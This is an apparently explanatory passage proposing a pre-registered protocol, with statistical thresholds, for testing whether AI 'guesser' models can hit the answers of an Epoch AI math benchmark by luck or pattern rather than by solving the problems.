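1. The outside group publishes the guessers' settings and the rules for passing before anyone runs them. It can use the public problems to choose prompts.
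2. One guesser sees only the required answer type. A second reads the whole problem and must answer within 16 tokens. A third may write up to 200 tokens and use ten 30-second Python calls to compute small cases, estimate sizes and fit formulas.
3. Each guesser gives one answer to every problem and can't leave any blank. In a separate test, it lists its ten most likely answers.
4. For a random sample of 50 problems, the authors write versions with different numbers. They also mark the versions whose answers a simple pattern would predict.
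5. Two mathematicians read the work behind every correct answer and decide whether it was luck, an unproved pattern or a solution. They also read an equal number of wrong answers, without knowing which are which.
6. Epoch AI publishes the number of hits for each guesser and tier, along with the mathematicians' verdicts, but not the problems.

The choice of model matters because the current leading models can solve most of the benchmark. A small token budget helps, and an older open-weight model would be a useful second guesser. It should not come from OpenAI, which had access to all the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version and the solutions to most of them. Records of models' reasoning could also provide evidence. In a discussion of o3-mini's results, Glazer mentioned having the model's reasoning on the private problems and planning to publish the authors' comments on it.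 The two mathematicians could sort such records into the same three categories to measure how often models guess when they are trying to solve a problem.

If a guesser's answers vary, 326 misses in a row would put the upper limit on its average guess rate at 0.91%, just low enough to support the claim. Seven or more hits would be strong evidence that the average exceeds 1%. One to six hits would be inconclusive, so the plan should specify in advance how many more attempts to make in that case. If a guesser always gives the same answer to a given problem, its average rate on these 326 problems is its share of hits, which would be 0.9% for three hits and 1.2% for four.

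Testing the claim on every problem by repeated attempts would take nearly 100,000 wrong answers. Epoch AI could instead use an open-weight model that has to answer immediately, and calculate the probability it assigns to each correct answer. If the probability for a problem were above 1%, the claim would be false for that problem and model, and the problem's author could rewrite the question to ask for something harder to guess.
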